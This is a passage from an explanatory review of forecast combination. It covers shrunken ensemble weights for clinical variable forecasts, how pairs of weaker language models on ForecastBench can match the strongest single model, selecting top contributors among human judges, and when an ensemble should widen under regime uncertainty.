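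The fitted weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. Fracarolli and Riezler shrink them towards the rank weights of the best five models, using the same formula as Tiwari and colleagues but with a constant of 500 instead of 50. Variables with few recorded values therefore rely mostly on the rank weights. Without shrinkage the error reduction was 9.2%, but Fracarolli and Riezler had chosen the shrunken version before looking at the test data. Unconstrained regression weights were unreliable. They reduced the error by 4.9% on average, but in one database their error was higher than the single best model's.

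Picking a single winner did poorly partly because of luck. When Fracarolli and Riezler chose each variable's model using half of the validation patients, the gain was only 1.2%. The 3.8% figure comes from different patients, so the comparison is rough. Bayesian model averaging and exponential weights gained only 3% to 4%, probably because they concentrated most of the weight on one model.

The benefit also varied by variable and horizon. Combining reduced the error by 11.9% for the third of variables with the fewest records and by 3.1% for the third with the most, compared with the best single model for each group. In one database, neural networks got most of the weight for heart rate, while copying the last value got the largest single weight for lactate, a blood test recorded far less often. The average gain fell from 14.5% for forecasts one hour ahead to 6.1% at 24 hours, as the models'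 errors became more alike.

Fracarolli and Riezler drew 150 random subsets of the 14 models and fitted weights for each. Sets of four to six models achieved about 90% of the full pool's gain, and sets of eight achieved 97%. Only four subsets, all pairs, did worse than the best single model. The formula for equally good models gives similar shares, 81% with four of the 14 models and 90% with six, although it measures the gain over a typical model instead of the best one.

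These figures are approximate, because they come from validation data and from five draws per size in each database. A forecaster who chose the members carefully might need fewer models. The members also have to differ. Combining four training runs of the same network improved on the best run by only 1% to 8%. Combining 14 different models gave an error 4% to 22% lower than combining the four runs did.

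Fracarolli and Riezler later added a much stronger model, a set of boosted trees fitted separately to each variable. It beat the previous best model by 1.7% to 11.1% and was the most accurate for well over half of the combinations of variable and hour. Combining the enlarged pool with weights fitted to each variable reduced the error by a further 2.9% to 5.9%, a significant gain in four of the five databases. An equal average of the pool was not significantly better than the trees alone in any database. The other models still contained useful information, but they were now too weak relative to the trees for equal weights. The researchers ran this test after seeing the original test results, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

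The study provides little evidence about regimes because Fracarolli and Riezler assigned patients at random to training, validation and test data, so all three cover the same period and hospital practices. A different four to six models could be best after a change in treatment.

### Weaker forecasters that help a group

A set of only weaker models can sometimes beat the strongest one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with 70 language models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events. They arranged the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group they excluded the model with the lowest Brier loss and combined every pair of the others, for 1,121 pairs in total. They learned the weights on half the questions and tested them on the rest.

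With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the excluded model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with eight for equal weights. These counts overstate how well the pairs did, because they depend only on the best pair in each group, out of about 70 on average, and nobody would have known in advance which pair that was. Among all the pairs, 28% with learned weights and 6% with equal weights matched or beat the excluded model. Luck probably raised the excluded model's score too, since Peng and colleagues identified it on the same test questions, and this makes the pairs look worse by comparison.

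Learned weights had the further advantage that they did not have to sum to one, so they could also correct probabilities that were generally too high. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual models cannot generally explain the gains. However, learned weights did especially well on finance questions, where the strongest models had Brier losses of 0.210 to 0.247. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.25, so those models were easy to beat. The random split could also put parts of the same question in both the training and test halves, which may have made the learned weights look better than they were.

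Using more than three models hardly helped. With learned weights, a weaker set matched or beat the strongest model in 11 groups when the set had two models, 12 when it had three, and 11 when it had four or five. Larger sets usually offered more combinations to search, so they should have done better by chance alone.

Peng and colleagues also describe work by Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who selected language models to combine into a joint forecast under a fixed limit on the number of samples. The leading models' forecasts were often highly correlated, so adding a somewhat weaker but more different model could improve the joint forecast more than adding another leading one.

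*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* applies a similar idea to people. It measures each judge's contribution relative to the group, keeps only the judges whose contribution is positive, and weights them by that contribution. With 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, this did better than equal weights and than weights based on each judge's own accuracy. The method also produced smaller groups of top contributors from the European Central Bank's survey. It relies on lasting expertise, since the judges it identified consistently outperformed the crowd, whereas the Covid-19 case models lacked that consistency.

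### Changing the width over time

Only three of the studies in the table let the number of models vary over time. Ray and colleagues chose new members every week but aimed for ten each time. In the other four studies, the set differs across series, variables or groups of models.

| Study | When or where the members change | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold and Shin | Every quarter | Varies, about three on average |
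| Samuels and Sekkel | Every quarter | Varies with the confidence set |
| Zhong | Every day | At most one in calm markets, two in stressed ones |
| Ray and colleagues | Every week | Ten, or fewer where forecasts are missing |
| Kourentzes and colleagues | Across series | Varies |
| Wang, Kang and Li | Across series | Varies |
| Fracarolli and Riezler | Across variables | One, three, five or 14, depending on the method |
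| Peng and colleagues | Across groups of language models | Two to five, fixed for each test |

Samuels and Sekkel's study comes closest to directly testing the effect of changing how many models are kept. Neither keeping the models in their confidence set nor keeping a fixed 10% of the models was consistently better.

The example with models A, B and C suggests when varying the number of models should help. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the router misreads each regime a third of the time. Its calm signals are right 89% of the time, because calm is common. After a calm signal, the average of A and B has an expected error of 1.19. Its stress signals are right only a third of the time, and the rest are false alarms on calm dates. After a stress signal, the average of all three models has an expected error of 1.59, compared with 1.75 for the average of B and C.

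Using two models after a calm signal and all three after a stress signal gives an overall error of 1.35, compared with 1.41 for always using pairs or always using all three. The set should therefore widen when the forecaster is unsure which regime applies, even if a narrower set would be best in the regime that applies. Onorante and Raftery's set similarly widens when the evidence is unclear.

Models outside the current set should stay in the pool with their records up to date, because a model that looked redundant can become the most accurate after a break. A changing set also needs evidence from each regime. Ray and colleagues think the most promising way to improve the case forecasts is to let the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in infections. They would do this only for models with records from several waves. Similar methods for influenza had data from years of past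 seasons.
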